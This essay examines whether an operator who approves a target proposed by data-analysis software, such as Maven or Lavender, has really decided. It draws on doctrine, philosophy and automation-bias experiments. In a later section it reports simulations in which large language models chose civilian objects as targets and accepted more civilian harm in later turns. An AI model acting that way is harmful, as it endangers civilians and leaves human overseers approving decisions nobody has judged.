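# Human self-determination in targeting decisions produced by data analysis

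## How does data analysis produce a target, and where do people decide?

Armed forces increasingly find their targets by analysing data. Software searches drone and satellite images, intercepted calls and messages, and the location records of phones, and proposes people or objects to attack. In most such systems a person has to accept the proposal before anything happens. Philosophers, lawyers and soldiers disagree about what that person contributes. On one view the decision to attack must begin in the judgement of the operator, the person who uses the system or approves what it proposes, and an operator who only confirms the machine's conclusion has not really decided at all. The value at stake is self-determination, which here means a person's capacity to decide and act on reasons they have weighed themselves. (In international law the same word usually means the right of peoples to govern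 themselves, a separate subject.)

Many of these systems are still in development, but the best-known one, the Maven Smart System, is in wide use. It is the main American platform of this kind, and the US Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands in October 2026, as Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts the number of users at roughly 80,000, but that estimate is extrapolated from a growth rate claimed by Palantir, the manufacturer.

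In a simplified case, an operator looks at a screen that shows a man's name, a score of 87 out of 100 and a button marked "approve". She has never heard of the man. Software produced the score by comparing records of his calls, messages and movements with those of suspected fighters. She can open some of those records, but she did not choose them and could not read them all. She presses the button, and the name goes to the people who will plan the strike.

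The case leaves out how long she took to decide. According to early press reports, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people in roughly this way, spent only seconds on each decision. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, calls that account likely incorrect. More seriously, the case also leaves out almost everyone else involved in the decision.

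### The targeting cycle

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) describes targeting as selecting targets, putting them in order and matching a response to each, in line with the commander's objectives. A target can be a building, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something that exists only on a network, and the response need not be lethal. Calling something a target does not give legal permission to engage it, and NATO requires a separate legal assessment before any engagement, covering military necessity, the distinction between military and civilian objects, proportionality and precautions.

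Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, drew on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners to explain how the process runs in NATO operations. Political leaders first approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military leadership. A cycle of six phases follows:

1. The commander turns the political aims into military objectives and tasks.
2. Staff develop individual targets and rank them.
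3. Planners match a weapon or other means to each target and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to units.
5. The units plan and carry out the attack, in a sequence of their own: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.
6. Staff assess the results, which feed back into the objectives.

The order is looser in practice, and phases often overlap.

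Most of what a layperson would call choosing a target happens while staff develop the list. Analysts study an enemy system as a whole, such as an air-defence network, to find the points where an attack would matter, and this alone can take months. They check that the intelligence is right, that attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives, and that the law and the rules of engagement permit it. They also consider what would happen if they left the target alone. The air, land, sea and special-operations commands nominate the targets that pass, and working groups review them several times. A board with legal and political advisers then presents them to the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each one.

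No single person selects the target. Ekelhof cites an estimate that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting, though she does not vouch for the number. It is hard to dispute that analysts have settled most of what a commander will know about a target by the time the commander sees it.

All this is doctrine, which describes how targeting should work. US Air Force doctrine, quoted by Ekelhof, warns that staff absorbed in daily detail can slide into "blind target servicing". Troops defending themselves skip the targeting cycle because they have no time for it.

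### From raw data to an attack

The man on the operator's screen entered this process as data. Sensors and intercepts gather far more data than people can examine. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and Ekelhof reported in 2018 that hundreds of young service members watching drone video could process only 10 to 15 percent of it. People decide where to fly the drones and whose phones to monitor, but what they see of the results has usually been filtered first.

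Fusion then joins the records that belong to the same person or thing. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) gives the example of a radar that clocks a vehicle at 45 miles per hour while a camera tracker measures 38. The system has to determine whether that is one vehicle or two. In conventional systems, engineers write the rules for such conflicts in advance, and the operator sees one dot on a map. Davidovic suspects that a conventional system would display only the reading with the highest confidence, perhaps with a count of how many other sensors agreed. The operator would then not see what the sensors disagreed about. For the man in the example, fusion ties a phone number to a name and an address. If he lent the phone to a cousin, the error starts at this step, and later steps may show no sign of it.

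But the technology also brings a real gain. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Maven project, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

The software then classifies data by attaching labels. On Maven, a computer-vision model finds an object in a video feed, a yellow box appears around it, and a person checks the label. This can work well for a tank, because the operator can see the tank in the box. When software labels a man a fighter based on phone records, the operator has nothing comparable to look at. Ekelhof points out that the choice of labels also matters. "Vehicle" describes an object, whereas "combatant" or "hostile intent" already contains much of the judgement the operator has to make.

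Scoring and ranking turn the labels and records into a list. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe how Lavender does this, relying mainly on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. The system combines patterns of calls and messages, social-media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score, ranks people by it, and flags those at the top for possible lethal action. In such a system, people can set a threshold, the score above which someone goes on the list. The operator sees a person's score and rank, but not the people just below the threshold, or which records raised the score unless the designers have provided for it.

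The number is also easy to misread because it measures resemblance. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe systems that mark a person as a potential target when his habits correlate with those of other suspected targets. The group he resembles may therefore include people nobody was certain about.

When software translates an intercepted call, the operator still has to draw a conclusion from it, but when software nominates a target, she receives the conclusion and is left to find a reason against it. Both kinds of software can make exactly the same mistakes, as Wood and colleagues note, but nomination lets people offload the decision about who might live or die.

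A legal adviser then examines the file, often alongside a software estimate of the likely harm to civilians. The adviser sees what the earlier steps put there. Even a correct legal answer may be incomplete. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a system may correctly identify combatants whom an army may lawfully attack and still miss reasons to doubt that it should. A well-known example in the ethics of war is the naked soldier, whom the enemy catches bathing. He is a lawful target, but many soldiers would hesitate to shoot him.

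A commander sitting with a board may approve the target, or an operator at a terminal may do so. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, as CSIS describes them, a user picks a detected target, compares the available means of attack by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the strike from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. The comparison concerns efficiency, and some of the people the smaller cell did without had been in a position to notice a mistake.

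Speed figures need similar care. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, Central Command reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes during the 2026 war against Iran, instead of the hours or days it once took. Those times cover only the delivery of the information, not how long the commanders then thought about it.

Last, a crew or unit carries out the strike. It may have a live image of the place and can call off the attack if the man is not there, but it has little direct knowledge of the records used to identify him as a target.

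People make choices all along this path, but two stages matter most for the argument about self-determination. At the data-input stage, before the system has produced any target, people choose the data, labels, criteria and limits it will use. At the approval stage, a person accepts or rejects a target the system has produced. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design for the Brazilian armed forces that includes both stages. Software helps to rank targets by criteria that the command has already defined, and any recommendation that could affect a weapon requires human approval and a justification that the approver can trace to its sources.

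Public debate tends to focus on the human decision at the end of the targeting process. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, objects that a human at that stage may be merely ornamental, and that focusing there draws attention away from how the data is prepared. Ekelhof similarly argued seven years earlier that technologies that determine what people see can influence an attack as much as those that release the weapon, and possibly more.

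### Five levels of human and machine control

How much the machine does varies from system to system. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- **L1:** a person selects the target and starts the attack.
- **L2:** a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
- **L3:** a program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack.
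- **L4:** a program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
- **L5:** a program selects and attacks in pursuit of goals that people set when they planned or activated the mission, and nobody intervenes after that.

The operator with the approve button works at L3. At L2, the operator chooses among alternatives, but if a program ranks ten names and she habitually takes the top one, she is in practice approving the program's selection, as at L3. Military writers often use broader categories, in which the human is "in the loop" (L1 to L3), "on the loop" (L4) or "off the loop" (L5).

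Amoroso and Tamburrini want L1 and L2 to be the rule, but would allow L4 for defences against incoming rockets. They consider L5 incompatible with meaningful human control, the widely shared but vaguely defined demand that human control over force be substantial and not only formal. They accept L3 for attacks on military objectives whose existence and position planners already know, arguing that people have then made the targeting decision during planning. They thereby concede that a human decision to attack can come before the approver sees anything.

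Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons also fall at different levels of the scale. A decision-support system (L2 or L3) analyses data and proposes targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. An autonomous weapon system (L4 or L5), once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not involve artificial intelligence, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun add that autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, whereas people can use decision support in almost any phase of the targeting cycle. With an autonomous weapon, people decide in general terms beforehand, for instance to attack a certain type of target, and the machine selects the specific target. With decision support, the user makes the specific decision. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can therefore kill directly, whereas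 a false identification by a decision-support system kills only if someone believes it and acts on it.

Whether a person decides to engage a target can depend on a weapon's setting, which can change from one hour to the next. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it on its own.

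International debate has focused mostly on autonomous weapons. Dorsey and Bo (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that decision-support systems have had comparatively little attention. That looks like a mistake if the worry is about who decides, because the worry applies to both. The British campaign group Article 36 holds that both technologies threaten legal frameworks built around "moments of morally engaged human decision-making". When an autonomous weapon strikes, no human picked that particular target, so any human decision must have come earlier, in the choice of target types and limits. When an operator approves a target nominated by a decision-support system, a human did pick the target, at least formally, but she may have become what Blanchard and Bruun call a "passive approver". If she added no judgment of her own, we have to look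 for the human decision among the people who chose the data and the criteria.

### Self-determination, control and responsibility

In Amoroso and Tamburrini's account, human control must act as a fail-safe against unlawful attacks, make someone accountable, and ensure that a moral agent rather than a machine takes decisions that affect people's lives. These functions correspond roughly to technical control, legal responsibility and self-determination. They are easy to confuse because a single approve button seems to provide all three.

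Self-determination differs from technical control, legal responsibility and the presence of a moral agent. Technical control is the power to make a system act or stop. The supervisor of an air-defence battery may have a working abort switch but no idea why the system picked one object and not the one beside it. Legal responsibility concerns who answers for the attack afterwards, and an army can attach duties to an officer's post whether or not the officer weighs anything. Regulations cannot assign self-determination in this way, because it depends on which reasons the person had, whether they weighed them, and whether different reasons would have led them to decide differently. The presence of a moral agent is not enough either, since a person who approves without thinking is still a moral agent.

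Bode, who understands human agency as the capacity to decide and act, argues that people and machines working together share it in varying proportions, and that we can't determine the proportion by examining the human or the machine alone. The operator in the example could have rejected the man as a target, and a court might ask her why she did not. How far the decision was hers depends on what she knew about him apart from the 87.

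## Why should the decision begin in the operator's own judgement?

Those who think that the operator's approval falls short of a human decision rely on an argument with five steps:

1. An attack on a person needs someone who has judged the reasons for it.
2. Someone who carries out a conclusion they cannot assess has not judged the reasons for it.
3. An operator who approves the output of an analysis she cannot follow carries out a conclusion she cannot assess.
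4. When software names the target, nobody before the operator has judged the reasons for attacking that particular person.
5. So an attack that rests on her approval alone lacks the judgement it needs.

An operator who cannot follow an analysis can sometimes still assess its conclusion. She may have no idea how a computer-vision model works, but she can look at the picture and see a tank. She could similarly assess the conclusion about the man scored at 87 if, say, a drone crew had watched him carry rockets to a launch site. Without such evidence, the score is her only reason to think he is a fighter, and the inference from "cannot follow" to "cannot assess" is sound.

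One could also dispute the claim that nobody before the operator has judged the case. The analysts who intercepted the calls were not considering whether to kill the man, and whoever set the threshold had never heard of him. But people who choose the criteria are arguably judging the reasons for attacking everyone who meets them. If so, the operator's own judgement matters much less.

### Where the argument comes from

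Writers on military technology seldom argue from the operator's self-determination. They usually appeal to control, responsibility or the dignity of the person under attack, and most of them have autonomous weapons in mind. Anyone making the argument about operators has to borrow from theirs.

The philosophical part of the argument goes back to Immanuel Kant. *Kantian Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (Ulgen, 2017) applies his ethics to robots and weapons. For Kant, a will is autonomous when it gives itself its own law, meaning that the person acts on a principle because her reason accepts it, not because somebody threatens her or she happens to want something. The principle must also be one on which everybody could act. This requires the ability to deliberate before acting, and nobody can deliberate without taking herself to be free to choose. Ulgen concludes that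 human beings have a "self-determining capacity" to act or not, and that machines have none. A soldier can question or break a rule, whereas a machine departs from its rules only when it malfunctions or someone has programmed it badly.

Kant's notion of judgement fits the operator's situation even better. For Kant, to judge is to recognise that a particular case falls under a general rule. An army's rule might be that its forces may attack enemy fighters, and the judgement would be that this man is one. The operator's superiors set the rule and scoring software makes that judgement, so the operator decides only whether to go ahead.

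Ulgen does not draw this conclusion. Ulgen thinks that remotely controlled and semi-autonomous weapons keep the human at the centre of decision-making, and leaves room for machines that track and identify people without killing them. Kant's theory also presents a difficulty. He values the capacity for rational conduct, whether or not a person uses it, and an operator who presses the button without thinking still has that capacity. The argument applies to her only if we add that some acts call for a person to use it. That seems right for killing. We would not say that a judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin had done her job just because she was capable of deliberating.

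In a 2016 paper for talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, Article 36 based the demand for meaningful human control on two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and someone who simply presses a fire button when a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising substantive control. The group wanted governments to work out how much control is enough, and did not offer these premises as a definition. It also said a commander would have to know the outcome sought, how the technology behaves, and the conditions in which it will operate.

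American diplomats made much the same observation about buttons, but for a different purpose. Since 2012 the Pentagon has required that autonomous weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it has avoided the word "control". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes the US delegation's explanation that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise little or no judgement when she is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes it recommends. The delegation added that automation can itself be a way to implement judgement. People can exercise their judgement earlier, when they design and set up the weapon, so whether an operator presses a button does not show whether anyone exercised judgement. Citing only the first point in support of the operator would misrepresent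 the delegation's position.

Bernhard Koch, a moral theologian at the Institute for Theology and Peace in Hamburg, published *Of Men and Machines* (2014) in the journal *Ethics and Armed Forces* while Germans were arguing about whether to buy armed drones. He observes that in urgent situations, people often cannot assess the information machines give them or understand the calculations behind it. In his view, they officially decide, but "in reality they just receive orders", and in the end it seems reasonable to let the machine decide.

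Koch starts with what happens to the operator, then turns to who answers for the death. He says that a weapon never decides anything, and that talking as if it did hides the real problem, which is that responsibility becomes so diffuse that people are willing to believe the machine decided.

A paper from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, links judging for oneself with taking responsibility. It traces human self-determination to the ancient and Christian idea of an inner freedom that enables people to do both. The operator with the 87 has to take responsibility without having judged for herself.

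### Who is wronged?

Writers often treat three different complaints as one: that the army wrongs the operator by using her as an instrument, that it wrongs the target, and that nobody can answer for the death. One of these can be true when another is false. If an officer announces that he will take the blame for every name on the list and then approves them all unread, somebody answers for the deaths even though nobody has judged the reasons for them. A soldier who thinks hard and then shoots the wrong man has wronged that man even though the decision was his own.

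The complaint on the operator's behalf draws on Kant's rule that we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, merely as a means. Armies routinely use soldiers as means, and Kant would object only if they used them *merely* as means. An army arguably does so when its rules require human approval but it gives the job to someone who has neither the time nor the information to form a view, because it then needs only her signature, not her judgement. Even the categories in which she thinks about the man being targeted come from the software.

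A decade later, Koch (2024) returned to this point in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, warning that we risk "acting without dignity ourselves" by outsourcing decisions about killing to algorithms. He connects the warning with *Innere Führung*, the German armed forces' principle of leadership and civic education, under which soldiers are expected to engage with the idea of dignity. The operator's complaint would stand even if the system never made a mistake, but it is fairly modest. What happens to her is much less bad than what happens to the man on her screen, and she has perhaps waived the complaint if she took the job knowing what it involved.

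The target can't have waived anything of the kind. Koch's version of the target's complaint starts with surgery. He thinks most of us would let a robot take out our appendix if robots did it better, because the operation serves the patient. Killing does not serve the person killed, so Koch holds that whoever kills must at least be aware of killing a human being. A weapon without consciousness cannot have that awareness, and to it a person is no different from a pile of stones. Koch admits that the argument "probably stands on shaky ground", since it rests on an intuition that not everyone shares. It also doesn't help much with decision support, because the operator already knows that the name belongs to a human being.

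Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, make a stronger case on the target's behalf. They think of soldiers on opposing sides as parties to a contract in which each gives up the right not to be attacked, but only to agents who understand what a human life is worth and can reason morally, including about whether to use their own right to kill. Machines cannot understand that worth because they have no projects and no sense of their own mortality. Nobody can transfer a duty or a privilege to something that cannot hold it. A soldier therefore cannot pass his privilege of targeting the enemy to a robot, and whoever deploys the robot breaks the contract and disrespects the people it kills.

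An operator is human and can hold the privilege. But if the privilege cannot pass to a machine, neither can the duty to consider whether to use it, so an operator who leaves that to the software still has the duty and has failed to perform it. This reasoning covers only people who accepted the contract by becoming soldiers, and Skerker and his co-authors leave conscripts to another argument. A civilian who is on the list by mistake never accepted the contract, and has the simpler complaint that nobody may attack him.

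The worry that nobody can answer for the death comes mostly from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose 2007 argument Skerker and colleagues set out step by step. Sparrow argues that it is wrong to wage war unless we can justly hold someone responsible for the enemy deaths we cause. With a sophisticated autonomous weapon, we could not justly blame the programmer or the commanding officer, we could not blame the machine, and there is no one else to blame. Waging war with such weapons is therefore wrong and treats the enemy like vermin.

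Two of the three co-authors had objected that if the machine never made a mistake, it would be hard to see why it matters whom we could have blamed for one. Sparrow later added that a just war requires a relationship between attacker and attacked, and that the robot comes between them. The co-authors reply that it could do so only if it were a full moral agent, in which case we could blame it after all.

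Decision support reverses this problem, because somebody did press the button and can be blamed, perhaps unfairly. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that the most pressing danger is that commanders might use machines as a pretext, not that machines might acquire a moral standing of their own. Filler begins with a remark by the American admiral Hyman Rickover that a person who delegates responsibility still has it. If Rickover was right, an empty approval leaves no gap in responsibility, because people must still answer for the decision even though none of them really made it.

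The five-step argument is strongest when it rests on the target's complaint. A man whom an army is about to kill is entitled to have somebody consider whether to kill him, and if the operator merely passes on the score, nobody has done so. Her self-determination therefore matters mainly for his sake. This account gives her less importance than the Kantian version does, but it explains why the army could not fix the problem by asking for her consent.

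### Does the judgement have to start with her?

The claim that the decision must begin in the operator's judgement could mean two things. On a strong reading, a human must have suspected the target before any software named him, and the software may only help check that suspicion. On a weaker reading, the name may come from anywhere, as long as the operator assesses the reasons for the attack and would have refused if they had been bad.

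The strong reading rules out far too much, though it has some appeal because people tend to follow a machine's recommendation once they have it. Of the five levels that Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish, only L1 could satisfy it. Even choosing among a program's suggestions (L2) would fail, and so would many decisions that involve no software. For example, an informant may volunteer a name, and an officer who spends a week checking the informant's story before he acts on it has surely made the decision his own.

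Philosophical accounts of personal autonomy do not require people to originate their own ideas. The philosopher Joseph Raz described the autonomous person as part author of his own life, which allows for other authors. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* grounds dignity partly in personal autonomy, understood as the capacity to govern ourselves in light of our values. A patient governs herself in this sense when she questions her doctor about the alternatives and then follows the doctor's advice. Kant tests a principle by asking whether everyone could act on it, regardless of who thought of it first.

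None of the authors discussed so far needs the strong reading, because the weak one meets their demands. Article 36 expressly allows the commander's information to come from wider human and technical systems, as long as it comes together at some point in an informed judgement. Koch complained in 2014 that people cannot assess what the machine tells them, but that complaint would no longer apply if they could. Ulgen wants deliberation, and Skerker and his co-authors want an agent who reasons morally about whether to kill. The American position may require even less of the operator, because it lets people exercise their judgement at the design stage. Koch's later argument requires only that the operator know she is killing someone.

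Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, also ask for less. These two international lawyers oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the law better than soldiers do. Their reason is that the laws of war permit soldiers to attack lawful targets but never oblige them to. They recall a story that George Orwell told about the Spanish Civil War. A half-dressed man jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot at fascists, but this was "visibly a fellow-creature", and he did not fire. (He also admitted to being a poor shot.)

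Shany and Shereshevsky quote the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who wants to protect "the freedom not to pull the trigger." They do not insist that a soldier act from compassion, and he may hold back on a whim. They care that he is able to hold back, which gives the people he might shoot some reason to hope.

Applied to decision support, this view implies that deferring to the software can itself be an exercise of agency, which is awkward for the five-step argument. Shany and Shereshevsky suppose that an operator defers because she thinks the software is better than she is at judging who is a lawful target. She remains free not to attack a lawful target. They consider this formal ability to choose enough for agency, however strong the pressure to agree, and point out that we hold soldiers criminally responsible for what they do under many other kinds of pressure.

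They are right that a score bears only on whether the man is a fighter, and that whether to kill him is a further question. But Orwell held his fire because of something he saw. The operator sees only a name and a number, neither of which could move her to spare anyone, so she has no occasion to use the freedom she still has. To be in Orwell's position, she would need to know something about the man himself and have time to think about it. This brings us back to the weak reading, which is the one worth defending. On that reading, the reasons need not start with her, but she must have made them her own before she acts on them.

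### How is this different from trusting an intelligence officer?

Soldiers have always acted on things they could not check. Ekelhof gives the example of an F-16 pilot who attacks a planned target with GPS-guided bombs. Other people have already taken the building through the targeting cycle, and the pilot receives its coordinates. At the release point the pilot drops the bomb, which steers itself to them. There may be cloud over the target, and the pilot may never see the building and cannot check that it matches its description in the file. By the standard of the five steps, the pilot carries out a conclusion without being able to assess it, yet few people would say that no human decided to attack the building.

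Before take-off, analysts, lawyers and a commander considered this particular building and could say why it was a target. The pilot relies on their judgement, so the argument's step about earlier judgement does not apply to the pilot's attack. In the case of the man scored at 87, someone could search the whole file and find nobody who had concluded, for reasons they could give, that he was a fighter.

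This reply seems sound to me only if its defenders give up the idea that the judgement must be the operator's.

If an analyst treats the score as a lead, spends two days investigating the man and writes down why he is a fighter, the operator at the end of the chain may trust that analyst as the pilot trusts the planners. The argument is against a chain in which everybody defers to the software and assumes that somebody else has checked. Human judgement further up the chain does not guarantee a sound decision either, since commanders can rely too heavily on their intelligence officers, as Shany and Shereshevsky note.

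Soldiers often obey orders without knowing the reasons for them, which raises a similar doubt. But an order comes from a person who had reasons for it, can sometimes be asked about them, and remains answerable for it. Koch's picture of people who merely receive orders from their screens is alarming because no person gave those orders.

People also delegate decisions all the time, and often they are right to. Ansgar Rieks, a retired German general, and Wolfgang Koch, a professor who works on the ethics of Europe's planned Future Combat Air System, defend the practice in the Ethics and Armed Forces interview *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*. Rieks thinks it would be disastrous for soldiers to surrender their responsibility to anyone, but sees no harm in leaving tasks to a machine, as train drivers do. Wolfgang Koch gives the example of a frigate under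 attack from missiles that skim the sea. The crew sees them so late that the defences have to run fully automatically, but the commander still decides whether to switch them on, and would not do so during Kiel Week, a maritime festival on the German coast.

The frigate's commander delegates well because he can assess the situation in which the machine will act, and has grounds for thinking that whatever comes in low and fast is a missile. An operator might have comparable grounds for trusting a scoring system if she knew how often it had been wrong about people like this man, but not if she had only heard that it is very good. Even excellent grounds would entitle her to delegate only the question of whether he is a fighter. If Skerker and his co-authors are right, she cannot hand a machine the question of whether to kill him.

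Rieks's safeguard is that the human can always override the system, though he recognises that this freedom is uncomfortable. Operators will have to explain themselves if they follow bad advice or reject good advice. When the German air force tested AI in operational planning, the operators said they would always have made the choice it suggested. That could mean that the operators and the AI had both judged well, or that the operators had stopped using their own judgement. Rieks concluded instead that an adviser is no help if it only confirms what people already think.

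Some philosophers doubt that any of this separates the new systems from older weapons. Skerker and colleagues acknowledge that someone who authorises a long-range strike may be just as unsure what is at the other end, may not know who will die, and has no relationship with the victims. Bernhard Koch raises the same problem for the slogan that algorithms reduce people to data points, since other military systems do that too and a consistent critic would have to object to them as well. Leveringhaus's freedom not to shoot does distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones, but it doesn't distinguish decision support, because the operator keeps that freedom until she approves, just as a gunner keeps it until he fires.

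Supporters of the argument would do best to accept the point. If an artillery crew shells a map square and nobody has considered who or what is in it, that attack lacks the judgement it needs, just as it would have in 1916. The argument separates attacks that somebody has thought about from attacks that nobody has. Software matters because it makes it easy to produce many attacks that nobody has thought about, even though someone has signed the form for each one.

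### What if the machine is better at it?

If the system is right more often than the people who review it, any mistaken refusal may lead to deaths, and so may the time the review takes. The operator's self-determination then begins to look like a luxury that endangers other people. Rieks mentions the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002. He says their anti-collision systems would have kept them apart if a human controller under enormous pressure had not intervened. In aviation, the technology now takes precedence over the person in such a conflict.

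Christof Heyns, a former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had an argument for human judgement that applies even if machines make no mistakes. As Shany and Shereshevsky quote him, people sometimes hold back where they could lawfully kill, because "it's lawful, but it's awful". If an army sets its machines to use force to the full extent of the law, they will lawfully kill people whom a soldier would have spared.

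It is uncertain whether it would do so. Heller (2023), a critic of such arguments, insists that anyone who counts the soldiers who show compassion must also count those who show none and kill civilians on purpose. It is hard to see how anyone could count either group. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a machine might outperform people by so much that its advantages outweighed their case for human choice. They also concede that a machine built to imitate human restraint would weaken that case, though they see few signs that any state plans to build one.

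All of them discuss autonomous weapons, where the army has to choose between the machine's accuracy and the soldier's restraint. With decision support it can have some of both. The software can identify who is probably a fighter, and a person can still consider whether to attack him. This causes delay and some wrong refusals, and the harm they do varies enormously. On the frigate, a minute's reflection could get the crew killed, but it does far less harm when the target is a man who sleeps at the same address every night.

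## When is approving a recommendation more than pressing a button?

Whether an operator can make the reasons for an attack her own depends largely on how the army arranges her job. To assess the reasons, she needs time, some evidence from outside the system, and an understanding of how the system errs. She also needs real alternatives and the authority to refuse without a penalty. If any one of these is missing, her approval can be a formality.

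### Five empty approvals

Suppose the operator has an hour to spend on the man scored at 87, knows the system's weaknesses, has alternatives and works for a commander who welcomes refusals. But she can consult only the call and location records that the software used to score him. If he lent his phone to a cousin who is a fighter, she will mistake the cousin's calls for his and grow more certain of the score as she reads. She needs evidence that could contradict the score, such as a drone crew's observations or the account of an informant who knows the man. A second program using the same phone records would repeat the mistake.

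She might instead have the drone footage but know nothing about how the system errs. The footage shows the man visiting four houses in one afternoon and leaving each after a few minutes. He looks like a courier for an armed group, so she approves. If she had known that the system gives high scores to people whose work involves calling strangers and moving around, she might have checked whether he delivers gas bottles.

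Sometimes nobody can tell the person approving a recommendation how the system errs. An official at the AI company Anthropic said the company's chief worry about military use was that it had not validated its model for compiling target lists, according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026).

What an operator learns about one system may not apply to the next. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which large language models chose the targets. All three models sometimes chose civilian objects, but Llama 3.1 did so about 3.5 times per simulation and Gemini 2.5 less than once. The harm to civilians that the models accepted also rose by about two thirds between the early and late turns. Newer models have replaced all three, so the rates are out of date, but an operator who judged one of these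 models by its early turns would have underestimated the harm it accepted later.

An operator with half a minute to decide may have a full file, a good manual and complete freedom to refuse, but no time to use them. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO compare this operator to a driver whose autonomous car suddenly hands back control in difficult traffic. The driver was never really in control but will be blamed for the crash. The paper calls this position a "moral crumple zone".

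The need for real alternatives is easier to overlook. Our operator may conclude, after careful work, that the man is probably a fighter. Her screen offers only "approve" and "reject", and since rejecting him means letting a fighter go, she approves. Nobody has shown her that a patrol could detain him, or that he leaves his family's house every morning at six. She made a careful judgement, but whoever designed the screen had already limited her choices. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), an American publication on defence policy, distinguishes this from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends. It is worse if the commander never sees the other options.

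Finally, she may doubt that the man is a fighter but know that refusing means writing a memo to a colonel, while approving takes one click. After a few memos, she will probably start keeping her doubts to herself. Devitt (2022), of the University of Queensland, argues that people deserve blame only if they knew the situation, could intervene and had agency over the decision. Devitt warns that militaries, which like to blame civilian deaths on a few bad apples, may also "cook" their good ones by surrounding conscientious people with software that nudges or coerces them into agreeing with it. An army can still reasonably ask operators to explain a refusal in a memo if it asks for one after approvals too.

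These conditions can be met to different degrees, and more of one can sometimes make up for less of another. The frigate commander, for example, has little time, but his familiarity with his defences makes up for it.

### What people do with bad advice

Psychologists and political scientists have tested part of this question. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, they played ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds to look. They gave an answer, received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

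Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

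These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure how much influence the advice had rather than the harm it did. The participants also had good reason to listen to advice, because they got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have got them 2.5.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which a robot gave people deliberately worthless advice. The 135 participants in a laboratory and 423 online were told that they were flying an armed drone and reminded that mistakes could kill children. They saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. After they answered,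 the robot gave its opinion, and they answered again before either firing a missile or withdrawing. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and it was programmed to disagree with participants at random half the time.

When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their answer in 58 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. In those trials, their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent, which is worse than guessing, in the second. They changed their minds about firing roughly as often. When the robot happened to agree with them, they became about 16 points more confident on a scale of 100, although they had gained no information.

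The participants' behavior was understandable. Nobody told them how well they or the robot were doing, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Measured against the five conditions, they had no evidence except a shaky memory and no way to learn how the robot erred. They did have time, since the last image stayed on the screen for as long as they wanted, and authority, since the robot had stressed that the decision was theirs, but these were not enough.

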